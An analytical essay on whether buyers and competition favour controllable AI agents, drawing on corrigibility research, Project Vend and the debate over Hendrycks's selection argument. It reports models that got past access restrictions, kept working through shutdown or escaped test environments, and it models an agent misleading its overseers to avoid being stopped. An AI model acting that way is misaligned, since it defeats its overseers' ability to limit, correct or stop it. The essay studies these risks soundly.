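# What Buyers and Developers Select For in AI Agents

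## How AI agents come to be chosen

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to act on it. If a customer tells a furniture shop that a table arrived broken, a chatbot can draft an apology, while an agent can look up the order, send the apology, refund the customer and book a courier to collect the table. These products are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025.

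Agents spread because people build, release and buy them, give them access to money and data, and keep paying for them. Writers on AI risk disagree about which agents those choices favour. Some think competition rewards agents that people leave to pursue open-ended aims with little supervision, and so gradually weakens human control. Hendrycks (2023) put this view in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Others think buyers prefer agents that have limited tasks and that they can correct and stop, so competition works as a safeguard.

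### Developers, deployers, principals and users

Suppose an online furniture retailer wants an agent to handle complaints. An AI company has trained a large language model, and a software firm has built an agent from it by adding instructions, a connection to order records and a way to make payments. Both companies are developers, because a developer trains the model or builds the agent, and decides whether to release it. The retailer is the deployer, because it uses the agent in its business. It is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A customer who contacts the agent about a broken table is the user.

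The user and the principal are often the same person, as when a programmer has a coding agent repair her own website, so the two are easy to confuse. In the retailer's case they are different parties with different interests. The customer wants her money back, while the retailer might prefer to give her a voucher. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so the customer's own shopping agent would be the user if it lodged the complaint.

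Legal writing divides the roles in other ways. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act separates providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. The retailer would count as a deployer under the Act too. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" only for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, and call the retailer the user and the customer the recipient.

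In Reed and colleagues' account, the human sets the goal and the agent works out the means. The agent changes its plan as new information comes in, can call on other AI systems for help, and carries out the plan itself. They call the human's part "goal autonomy" and the part granted to the agent "solution autonomy". The retailer asks for settled complaints and cannot know in advance how the agent will settle each one. The AI company knows where its model tends to fail but not that a furniture shop will let it pay refunds, and the retailer may never hear about those failures.

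### Variation, retention and differential success

The comparison between markets and natural selection depends on three conditions, classically stated by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) in *The Units of Selection*. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's statement perhaps the most commonly cited. The conditions are that individuals in a population differ, that the differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and that offspring resemble their parents in fitness. While these conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that he was assuming little else. Inheritance may be genetic or cultural, and nothing has to be scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds undergo selection even in a surplus of broth.

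Hendrycks calls the conditions variation, retention and differential fitness. Software meets them without much strain.

- **Variation.** Agents on sale differ in the model underneath, the instructions, the tools, and how often they stop to ask. One complaints agent drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, and another simply pays them.
- **Retention.** New versions resemble old ones because developers reuse code and training data and imitate rivals. Similarity is enough, and nothing needs to reproduce. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a trait of one model can turn up in many products at once.
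- **Differential success.** Some designs win customers and imitators while others disappear. The fitness of a design is how widely people use, copy and renew it.

The conditions for selection don't determine which trait will win, because that depends on the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA that an enzyme copies. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. For AI agents, the environment consists largely of buyers, rivals, laws and insurers. Showing that selection acts on agents is therefore the easy part, and it doesn't establish whether controllable agents do well.

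There is a further complication, which is clearest in the Price equation, the formula that Hendrycks cites as the formal basis for the conditions:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is how much of some trait design i has, wᵢ is the factor by which its customer base grows, and bars mark averages, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. The covariance term measures the effect of buyers' choices and is positive when the customer bases of designs with more of the trait grow faster. The last term measures the effect of developers' changes to a design between versions.

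In this invented example, a developer's update cancels the effect of buyers' choices. Two complaints agents start with 100 customers each. One always asks a clerk before paying a refund (z = 1) and the other never does (z = 0). A year later the cautious agent has 150 customers and the other has 50, so buyers have raised the share of businesses with the check from 50% to 75%. The cautious agent's developer then ships an update that switches the check off for a third of its customers. That leaves 100 of the 200 businesses with the check, and the share returns to 50%. The covariance term, from buyers' choices, is +0.25 and the revision term, from the update, is −0.25, so the net change is zero.

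Developers revise AI agents on purpose, whereas mutation in nature is mostly undirected. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature a user encounters. This control also lets a developer add a safeguard that no buyer asked for.

### Where people choose

The AI company makes the earliest choices, before it has an agent to sell. Staff decide what to reward, and training pushes the model towards whatever behaviour scores well. They can observe that behaviour, but with most current methods they cannot directly set, or reliably identify, the objective behind it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a system trained on mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and nobody will find out until the two are in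 different places. Similarly, a retailer's agent rewarded for closing complaints might learn to make complainants give up.

Next the developer decides whether to release the system. Carlsmith divides this decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. Profit, prestige and fear that a competitor will release first encourage release, while lost sales from an unreliable product, legal trouble and concern about harm to others discourage it. Developers have fuller evidence now than anyone will have later, because they hold all their test results. But tests cover only the situations that testers thought of, and a sufficiently capable system has a reason to behave well during testing if release would serve its aims.

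At purchase, the retailer makes the choice with much less information. Staufer and colleagues found that, of the 30 agents in their Index, 25 had no published internal safety results, 23 had no published information on testing by outsiders, and nine had published scores on capability tests. A buyer can therefore compare prices, features, demonstrations and data-security certificates, but will struggle to compare how often each agent oversteps its instructions. The Index covers only public documents up to the end of 2025, and its compilers ran no tests, so a large customer may well learn more in private negotiation. For other buyers, Hendrycks's remark applies that merely appearing useful can also make a product more likely to be adopted, and the same is presumably true of appearing controllable.

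After buying the agent, the retailer has to decide which tools, data and money it may use and which actions it may take. This choice can matter more than the purchase. Breeze, the software company HubSpot's tool for assembling agents, requires approval for actions by default, but a business can let agents run in the background without it. Two retailers can therefore buy the same product and end up with very different agents. Staufer and colleagues observe that in such cases the platform cannot anticipate every use and the deployer cannot inspect the underlying model.

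The person using an agent often decides whether to permit an action when the agent asks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code may not reveal harm from these actions, since a command can delete data or opening a file can expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Respondents who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without a close look more often than the rest. These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative, and the results may not apply to other workers, such as refund clerks. Still, they are a reason to doubt that requiring approval gives people control in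 practice.

By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the retailer has its own evidence from settled complaints, refunds paid and the monthly bill. How well it can reconstruct what the agent did depends on the product. According to Staufer and colleagues, ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions, while 12 offer no monitoring of usage or only a notice when the customer hits a limit. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run autonomously document none.

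Switching away from a product can also be difficult. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) explains that model providers can lock in the firms that build on them by bundling in developer tools and other features. A large enterprise customer can put notable pressure on a provider, while individual consumers have influence mainly in aggregate. Lock-in alone can therefore keep a product in use for a while, as it did with Internet Explorer. According to Hendrycks, Microsoft propped the browser up by stopping people from removing it and by making certain websites depend on it. Users still drifted away as it grew slow and insecure, and Microsoft's replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Buyers of agents can sometimes switch more easily, because nine of the 30 products in the Index let customers choose among models from different companies and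 so change models without leaving the product.

The customer with the broken table has no say at any of these points. She can shop elsewhere if she realises she is dealing with an AI, but 21 of the 30 agents have no documented practice of disclosing this by default, and enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the deployer.

### Why open-ended goals cause concern

The retailer could give its agent either of two instructions. "Settle this complaint" is a bounded goal. The agent can complete it, and after that has no reason to do more. "Increase our profit" is open-ended, because there is always more profit to make. Much of the worry about AI risk attaches to goals of the open-ended kind, and the reasoning goes by the name of instrumental convergence. Money, computing power, access to systems and continued operation help with almost any goal. An agent that makes plans and understands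 its situation therefore has a reason to gather them and to avoid shutdown, unless the goal itself rules this out. ("Reason" implies no feelings or wishes. It means that plans with those steps in them serve the goal better.)

Carlsmith argues that a long-term objective gives an agent time to recoup the effort of winning trust or acquiring resources, while a short-term objective weakens those incentives and makes the agent more likely to give up power once it is done. A short-term objective doesn't remove the incentives, however. An agent halfway through handling a complaint still does better by staying switched on until the refund clears, and a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. Nor does a limited task guarantee modest behaviour. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which OpenAI trained AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Rewarded only for hiding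 or finding, the systems learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, even though each game ends.

Philosophers dispute how much the instrumental convergence argument establishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue them. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The catastrophic version of the argument requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems he examines establish this.

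The comparison between the retailer's two instructions mostly holds despite his objection. An agent told to increase profit can use extra money and access long after an agent told to settle a complaint has no more use for them. How an agent responds to that depends on what else its training has led it to weigh, which is what a buyer is least able to see.

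## Autonomy, controllability and bounded goals

Arguments about which agents competition favours depend on how autonomous an agent is, how controllable it is, and whether its goal has an end. Each of these traits can change while the other two stay fixed, though they often occur together and are easy to treat as one.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or directing it. Staufer and colleagues rate it on a five-level scale based on the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the agent and makes the decisions, at level 2 the user and agent plan and carry out the work together, and at level 5 the agent works alone while the user watches. One product can cover several levels. A chat assistant may work at level 1 in ordinary conversation and anywhere from level 3 to 5 on a long research task.

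Controllability is how reliably a principal can limit, correct or stop an agent. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) borrows its definition of control from research on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In this scheme, control operates before or during an action, whereas oversight reviews the action afterwards or sets policy. A retailer that reviews its refunds every Friday has oversight. If its payment system also blocks any refund above $50, it has some control.

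A bounded goal is one the agent can finish, but the wording of an instruction doesn't always show whether a goal is bounded or open-ended. "Answer whatever complaints arrive" never ends, but each complaint is a bounded task, and the instruction gives the agent no reason to generate more complaints. "Settle this complaint at the lowest possible cost" ends when the complaint is settled, but until then there may always be a cheaper settlement to look for. A useful test for an open-ended goal is whether more time, money and access would always help.

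High autonomy is compatible with control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the automatic systems that run fuel injector pumps. These work too fast for a person to supervise, but engineers can keep them within limits because they have worked out in advance the situations where those limits must hold. Low autonomy doesn't guarantee control. An agent that handles complaints may ask a clerk to approve every refund, but if the approval is only a formality, nobody is limiting or correcting what the agent does.

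Bounded goals make control easier because a programmer can write down what an agent may and may not do in a narrow task. Manheim and Homewood think this is impossible with present methods once the context changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended.

### Learned goals, assigned tasks and permissions

An agent's behaviour depends on its assigned task, its permissions and its learned goals. A retailer buying an agent writes the task, such as "settle this complaint", and grants the permissions, which determine what the agent may use and do. The retailer cannot set or see the learned goals, which are whatever the model's training has led it to pursue, avoid or weigh.

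An agent's assigned task can conflict with the tendencies it learned in training. For example, if training has left a model with a tendency to push customer ratings as high as possible, an agent assigned a bounded task by a retailer may keep messaging the customer after the refund has cleared, to coax out a better rating. The opposite mismatch also occurs, when an agent is instructed to increase profit but has learned habits that get in the way.

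Permissions restrict an agent whatever its learned goals are. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot overpay anyone unless it finds a way around the restriction. Controllability therefore depends partly on controls outside the model, such as spending caps, access rights and stop buttons, which the retailer can inspect and change. It also depends on how the model responds when somebody uses those controls.

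### Corrigibility

The term corrigibility comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues' *Corrigibility* (2015), which calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. The paper lists four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. It must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agents it builds have to be corrigible too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) extends the definition to cover correction by users as well as developers.

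Soares and colleagues used a simple model to show why a stop button is not enough. An agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always chooses the option with the highest expected score. It scores points for its work if nobody presses the button and c points for shutting down if somebody does, where c is a number the designers have to choose.

In a hypothetical example, finishing the work is worth 10 points to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent could mislead them and cut that chance to 10%, but this would reduce the value of its work by 1 point.

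- Behaving honestly scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c.
- Misleading the programmers scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c.

Misleading the programmers scores higher than honest work whenever c is below 7.75. Raising c too far creates the opposite problem. If the agent could give up 1 point to raise the chance that they press the shutdown button to 90%, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, it would score 0.9 + 0.9c, which beats honest work once c is above 10.25. The model's remedy is to make shutting down worth as much as finishing, so the agent gains nothing by steering the programmers either way.

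Making an agent indifferent to shutdown is an incomplete remedy. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), it removes some of the incentives to interfere, but does not ensure that the agent is honest or that the agents it creates will obey a stop command. Soares and colleagues left the problem open. Agents now on sale do not maximise a formula that their designers wrote down, so the model cannot predict how a particular product will behave. It does show that an agent with a stop button can still have a reason to interfere with it.

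*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. A complaints agent that pays every customer who claims to be the shop's manager is easy to steer, but the retailer does not control it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. That definition would rule out an agent that talks a clerk into approving things.

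Two mathematical papers support treating corrigibility as separate from an agent's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for making an agent accept correction whatever its goal is. *Core Safety Values* proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an agent could accept every correction and still do harm on balance, or refuse correction and do good. Both papers concern idealised agents, and neither shows how often the two traits occur together in products.

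### Four combinations of goal and controllability

| | People can limit, correct and stop it | People cannot reliably do so |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded goal** | A scripted refund agent | An agent that resists being stopped during a short task |
| **Open-ended goal** | An agent running a shop for profit under supervision | A self-funding agent that nobody can stop |

The scripted refund agent checks the order number, pays any refund up to $50 and closes the case. It is highly autonomous, since it may handle a thousand cases overnight with nobody watching, but the retailer can lower the limit or switch it off in the morning. If a badly written rule produces a thousand wrong refunds, the retailer can rewrite the rule and the agent will follow the new one. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. The problem they study arises only when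 an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking its programmers out of pressing it.

A more capable agent on an equally limited task can be harder to stop. Suppose the agent is halfway through moving the retailer's order records to a new database when the retailer tells it to stop. The task isn't done until every record has moved, so an agent whose training favoured finishing tasks has a reason to carry on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews tests in which some leading models often kept working through a shutdown, although clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. Thorstad compares such models to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it on command. A model may likewise favour carrying on and still stop when asked.

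Thorstad, writing about catastrophe, thinks a clear, emphatic request to stop would weigh heavily with many agents. A retailer has reason to worry about much smaller failures, because an agent that takes another minute to stop can corrupt a lot of records. Users can also lack control over an agent that doesn't resist them. Staufer and colleagues found that users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, cannot easily steer or interrupt the agent between making a request and getting the result.

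In *Project Vend*, Anthropic tested an open-ended goal under close supervision in its own office. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, keep notes and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, unknown to the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

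Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave numerous discount codes to employees who pressed for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests, which would mean that the training interfered with its assigned task.

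Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did better. Claudius ran on newer models, had better tools for tracking customers and stock, and reported to a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The AI chief executive may have been a hindrance, since it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

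People controlled the money and could overrule the agents. Claudius had no payment interface, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. When the two agents were about to agree a contract fixing the January price of onions, an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the AI chief executive cancelled the plan. But customers could also influence how the shop was run. One employee convinced Claudius that staff had elected a colleague as its actual chief executive, and the supervisors had to reverse the appointment. By the definitions above, Claudius was controllable and also somewhat submissive.

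Andon Labs went on to open a real shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the company told Luna to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, and that Luna failed to schedule staff for the opening day. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's two workers and intervenes when necessary. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) includes a passage in which the company's founders say they monitor every interaction. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that the shop was losing money fast. The experiments show that people can supervise an agent with an open-ended goal, but because neither company depended on its shop for income, it remains unclear whether doing so is profitable.

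A hypothetical self-funding agent sells a service online, pays for its own computing out of the income, and keeps copies of itself with several hosting firms. Its creator has lost the passwords. To stop it, the payment company and all the hosts would have to act, because each controls only a part. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes this difficulty for agents in general. Many parties share control, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system may get around attempts to halt it. If the agent relied on a commercial model, the model's developer could still cut it off, but no developer could do so if the agent ran its own copy of a freely downloadable model.

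Few people would knowingly buy a self-funding agent, because the agent would control its own earnings. In its first report on the shop, Anthropic described an AI that could improve itself and make money without human involvement as a new kind of economic and political actor.

### Persistence and control

A buyer who wants a controllable agent can select only for what they can observe, such as a stop button, requests for approval, a log, and good behaviour during a trial. An agent may behave well in a trial because it is corrigible, because it is submissive, or because it is not capable enough to get around a restriction. In the last case, the good behaviour could disappear with the next upgrade.

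OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways past it. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model spent about an hour finding a way through the barrier to outside access, a step where earlier models had given up, and then published the results.

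OpenAI attributes both the model's usefulness and its misbehaviour to persistence, which lets it solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions. Buyers who want hard jobs finished without constant questions are paying for persistence. Earlier models tended to give up, which made them worse products but also kept them within their limits, so making models more persistent removed an unintended safeguard.

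Developers can put a deliberate safeguard in its place. OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it, because a series of steps can lead to a bad outcome even when each looks acceptable. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training the new model to remember them made it follow them for longer, which presumably made it more useful as well as easier to control. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks.

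These are OpenAI's findings about its own model. A day after publishing them, Perez recounts, the company disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The faults in the long-running model came to light while only OpenAI's staff were using it. The company's standard pre-deployment tests had missed them, and a customer's trial would probably have missed them too.

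Some methods of making agents easier to stop reduce their performance. Thorstad examines one by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and so no reason to avoid being switched off. The agents collect coins on a small simulated grid and can step on a square that postpones the end of the game. Ordinary agents learn to postpone it when that brings more coins within reach. The indifferent agents postpone it only about half the time, however many extra coins are on offer, so there is no upper limit to the number of coins they can miss. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem. This is a toy setting and only one of several methods, but a buyer who compared such agents by results would see only that the indifferent ones collected fewer coins.

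A similar trade-off may arise over how often agents consult people. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, users may want agents to consult them less as agents become more reliable, while developers may want agents to keep consulting users so that they stay involved and can catch misbehaviour.

### What a purchase can reveal

The retailer knows the agent's task and permissions because it sets them. It can observe autonomy fairly well by counting how often the agent asks for approval, although the count will change with the settings.

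The retailer can only partly check controllability. During a trial it can press stop in the middle of a refund, lower the spending cap or withdraw a password, and see what happens. This tests the controls outside the model, but gives little evidence of what the model will do when stopping means abandoning a nearly finished job, or when it has found a way round the cap. Such situations may not arise until months after the purchase, and an agent that never met one during the trial may be corrigible or may just not have had the opportunity to resist.

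Whether an agent gets stopped also depends on the retailer's own staff. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening involved no stop. Among incidents with AI agents where a stop had been possible, the technical means were mostly what was missing, while for informational and economic harms the gap was mostly legal or institutional. A collection of harmful incidents leaves out cases in which somebody stopped a system in time, so the 80% does not measure how often stopping works. Still, a buyer would benefit from deciding in advance who may stop the agent and what would prompt them to do so.

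Purchases reveal least about an agent's learned goals, and public rankings don't fill that gap. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores models by their bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine business. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about $11,200. These results show a retailer which model earns more in the simulation, but not whether either model would stop when told to.

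Buyers' choices can change how common a trait is even if no buyer knows it exists, because the covariance term in the Price equation doesn't depend on that knowledge. If persistent agents also tend to be more willing to get around restrictions, buyers who reward persistence will spread that willingness too.

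## The argument that competition rewards open-ended agents

Agents that nobody can control could spread even if nobody wants them. Hendrycks argues that firms will try to keep up with their rivals through a series of steps that each look sensible, and will end up with agents that are hard to limit or stop. He illustrates this with a story about future companies, which he calls speculative and far from certain. The reasoning behind the story has four premises.

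1. Agent designs differ, and developers copy and adapt the ones that do well.
2. Rivalry pushes firms to give agents vaguer and broader tasks, and to drop checks that no longer seem necessary.
3. Agents under weaker constraints have more options, so they tend to do better than agents under stronger ones.
4. Firms with the more successful agents take business from the rest, and the rest copy their agents.

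He concludes that the most widespread agents will tend to deceive people, gather power and avoid being switched off. He calls such agents selfish, but uses the word only to describe their behaviour, without implying a motive.

### Copying between rivals

Software easily meets the minimum conditions for selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) don't dispute this, but they object that a process can meet these conditions and still have little in common with evolution in the wild. In a textbook case of natural selection, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents and differ from them by small, accidental changes. AI developers, by contrast, revise their products on purpose, borrow features from competitors, and replace whole systems at once.

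This difference matters for predictions about instincts that build up over many generations, such as an animal's drive to survive, but it matters less for a simple commercial feature. If retailers prefer a complaints agent that pays refunds without asking a clerk, every developer can soon offer one. Borrowing between rivals makes such a feature spread faster, and it would do the same for a popular safeguard.

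### Broader tasks and fewer checks

In Hendrycks's story, a company has an AI that produces targeted advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year of good results, the managers realise it would be more efficient to ask for a new marketing campaign based on past successes. The AI may then get access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire staff so that it can carry out its plans. People check its work carefully at first, but stop after months or years without a correction. Companies that resist the trend lose out to those that follow it.

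A clean record is weaker evidence than the managers in the story think. Suppose the AI has made 300 advertisements without a serious mistake. Its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate about one in twenty runs of 300 would have none. The record also covers only advertisements made to detailed instructions, so it is a poor guide to how the AI will handle a bank account. A firm that understood this would keep checking, but the cost of checking appears in its accounts every month and the benefit only when something goes wrong.

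In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern explains why a firm gains more by removing the person from a system's decisions as the rest of the system improves. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can never save more time than that step took. If a person accounts for half the time a trading algorithm needs for each decision, improving everything else can at most double its speed.

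Suppose a retailer's staff take ten minutes to settle a complaint, eight to investigate it and two for a clerk to approve the refund. An agent that cuts the investigation to almost nothing makes the process five times as fast, and the clerk's approval then takes up nearly all the remaining time. If the clerk approves only the largest tenth of refunds, the average approval time falls to 12 seconds, and the process is 50 times as fast as before the agent. Removing the clerk entirely would save those last 12 seconds but lose the check on the refunds where a mistake costs most.

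Gwern gives the example of chess played with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. Players could tell when human help had started to hurt because chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, whereas a retailer has more trouble telling whether a clerk's refusals save money or drive customers away. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain.

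### Tools that wait for a person to act

Gwern was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested that people could build powerful AI as a tool that works out the best action and displays it, leaving a person to carry it out. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern replied that users want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for getting there.

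Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can act can choose which examples to learn from, look things up and test its own ideas. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then surpassed people by playing against itself. He adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

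Most of the actions described in this part of Gwern's essay happen while a developer is building or running a model, such as choosing training examples or deciding how long to compute. AlphaGo's actions were moves on a board. A developer could train a model by letting it act and then sell a product that only drafts replies for a clerk, so the argument doesn't show that products need wide permissions. Gwern's reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he summarises as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

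However, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, even if developers would prefer docile tools. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The page also gives a simpler reason for the spread of agents, which is that AI companies build them because users want them.

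### Weaker constraints

Hendrycks applies reasoning much like Gwern's proof to the rules firms give their agents. A responsible firm tells its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that gives it an advantage. Hendrycks therefore expects it to do better overall.

The extra options are worth having only if the penalties for using them are small or rare. Suppose an agent could gain $1,000 for a retailer by misleading a customer, and exposure would cost the retailer $50,000 in fines and lost trade. If one deception in a hundred is discovered, the expected penalty is $500 and the dishonest agent earns more than an honest one. If three in a hundred are discovered, the expected penalty is $1,500 and the honest agent does better. The premise may therefore hold in some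 markets but not others. Hendrycks recognises that detection matters, and expects people to copy AIs that succeed by harmful or illegal methods "as long as we do not detect their bad behavior".

Hendrycks uses the history of AI to argue that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero started with only the basic rules of chess and taught itself the rest, and large language models picked up abilities their developers had not anticipated. In his view, developers gave up transparency and control at each stage because they were competing to build the most impressive systems.

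Boudry and Friederich point instead to flying and nuclear power, which both became safer over the decades. Airlines did so while competing for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation and liability law as well as customers for the improvement in safety. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and engineers understand much less about how it works. Another difference is that every passenger cares whether the plane lands safely, while few people who wanted a strong chess program cared whether they could follow its reasoning. Competition improved safety where customers were paying for it, and Hendrycks's history of AI is mostly about properties that customers had little reason to notice.

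### Breeding and competitive pressure

Boudry and Friederich think dog breeding is a better model for AI than evolution in the wild. Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient, and they too are products of selection. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself.

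Critics conclude that Hendrycks moves between two senses of natural selection. He uses a broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical of selection in a narrower sense, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could select for the most lethal systems, just as people have bred some dogs for aggression. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves without human supervision, like domestic animals gone feral, could be a grave danger. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry treats this as a better-founded worry than instrumental convergence. He writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, while instrumental convergence depends on contested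 assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix written before their paper. He argues that people nominally in control of AI often have little real choice. A company that selected against selfishness could end up with less competitive agents, and other companies could build selfish ones anyway. He thinks competition drives most of developers' choices, so he sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and he suggests that nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. He adds that people may come to depend on agents before discovering the agents' flaws, much as it is now too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

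The reply is right that a breeder with competitors has to breed what customers will buy. But competition pushes her towards selfish animals only if customers reward selfishness, knowingly or not, which the reply takes for granted. If customers pay more for agents that stop when told, the same pressure pushes developers towards those. Calling every commercial choice "natural selection" does not help Hendrycks either, because natural selection in that sense also produced meek dogs, so it gives no reason on its own to expect selfish agents.

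Hendrycks's point about dependence is harder to answer. He imagines two AIs, one that is easy to deactivate and another so integrated into daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient. People are much more likely to switch off the first, so the second lasts longer, whatever its owner wanted when buying it. An owner can put down a dog that bites, but a retailer whose orders, payments and stock all run through one agent may put up with a lot of bad behaviour before replacing it. This can happen without the retailer or the agent planning it.

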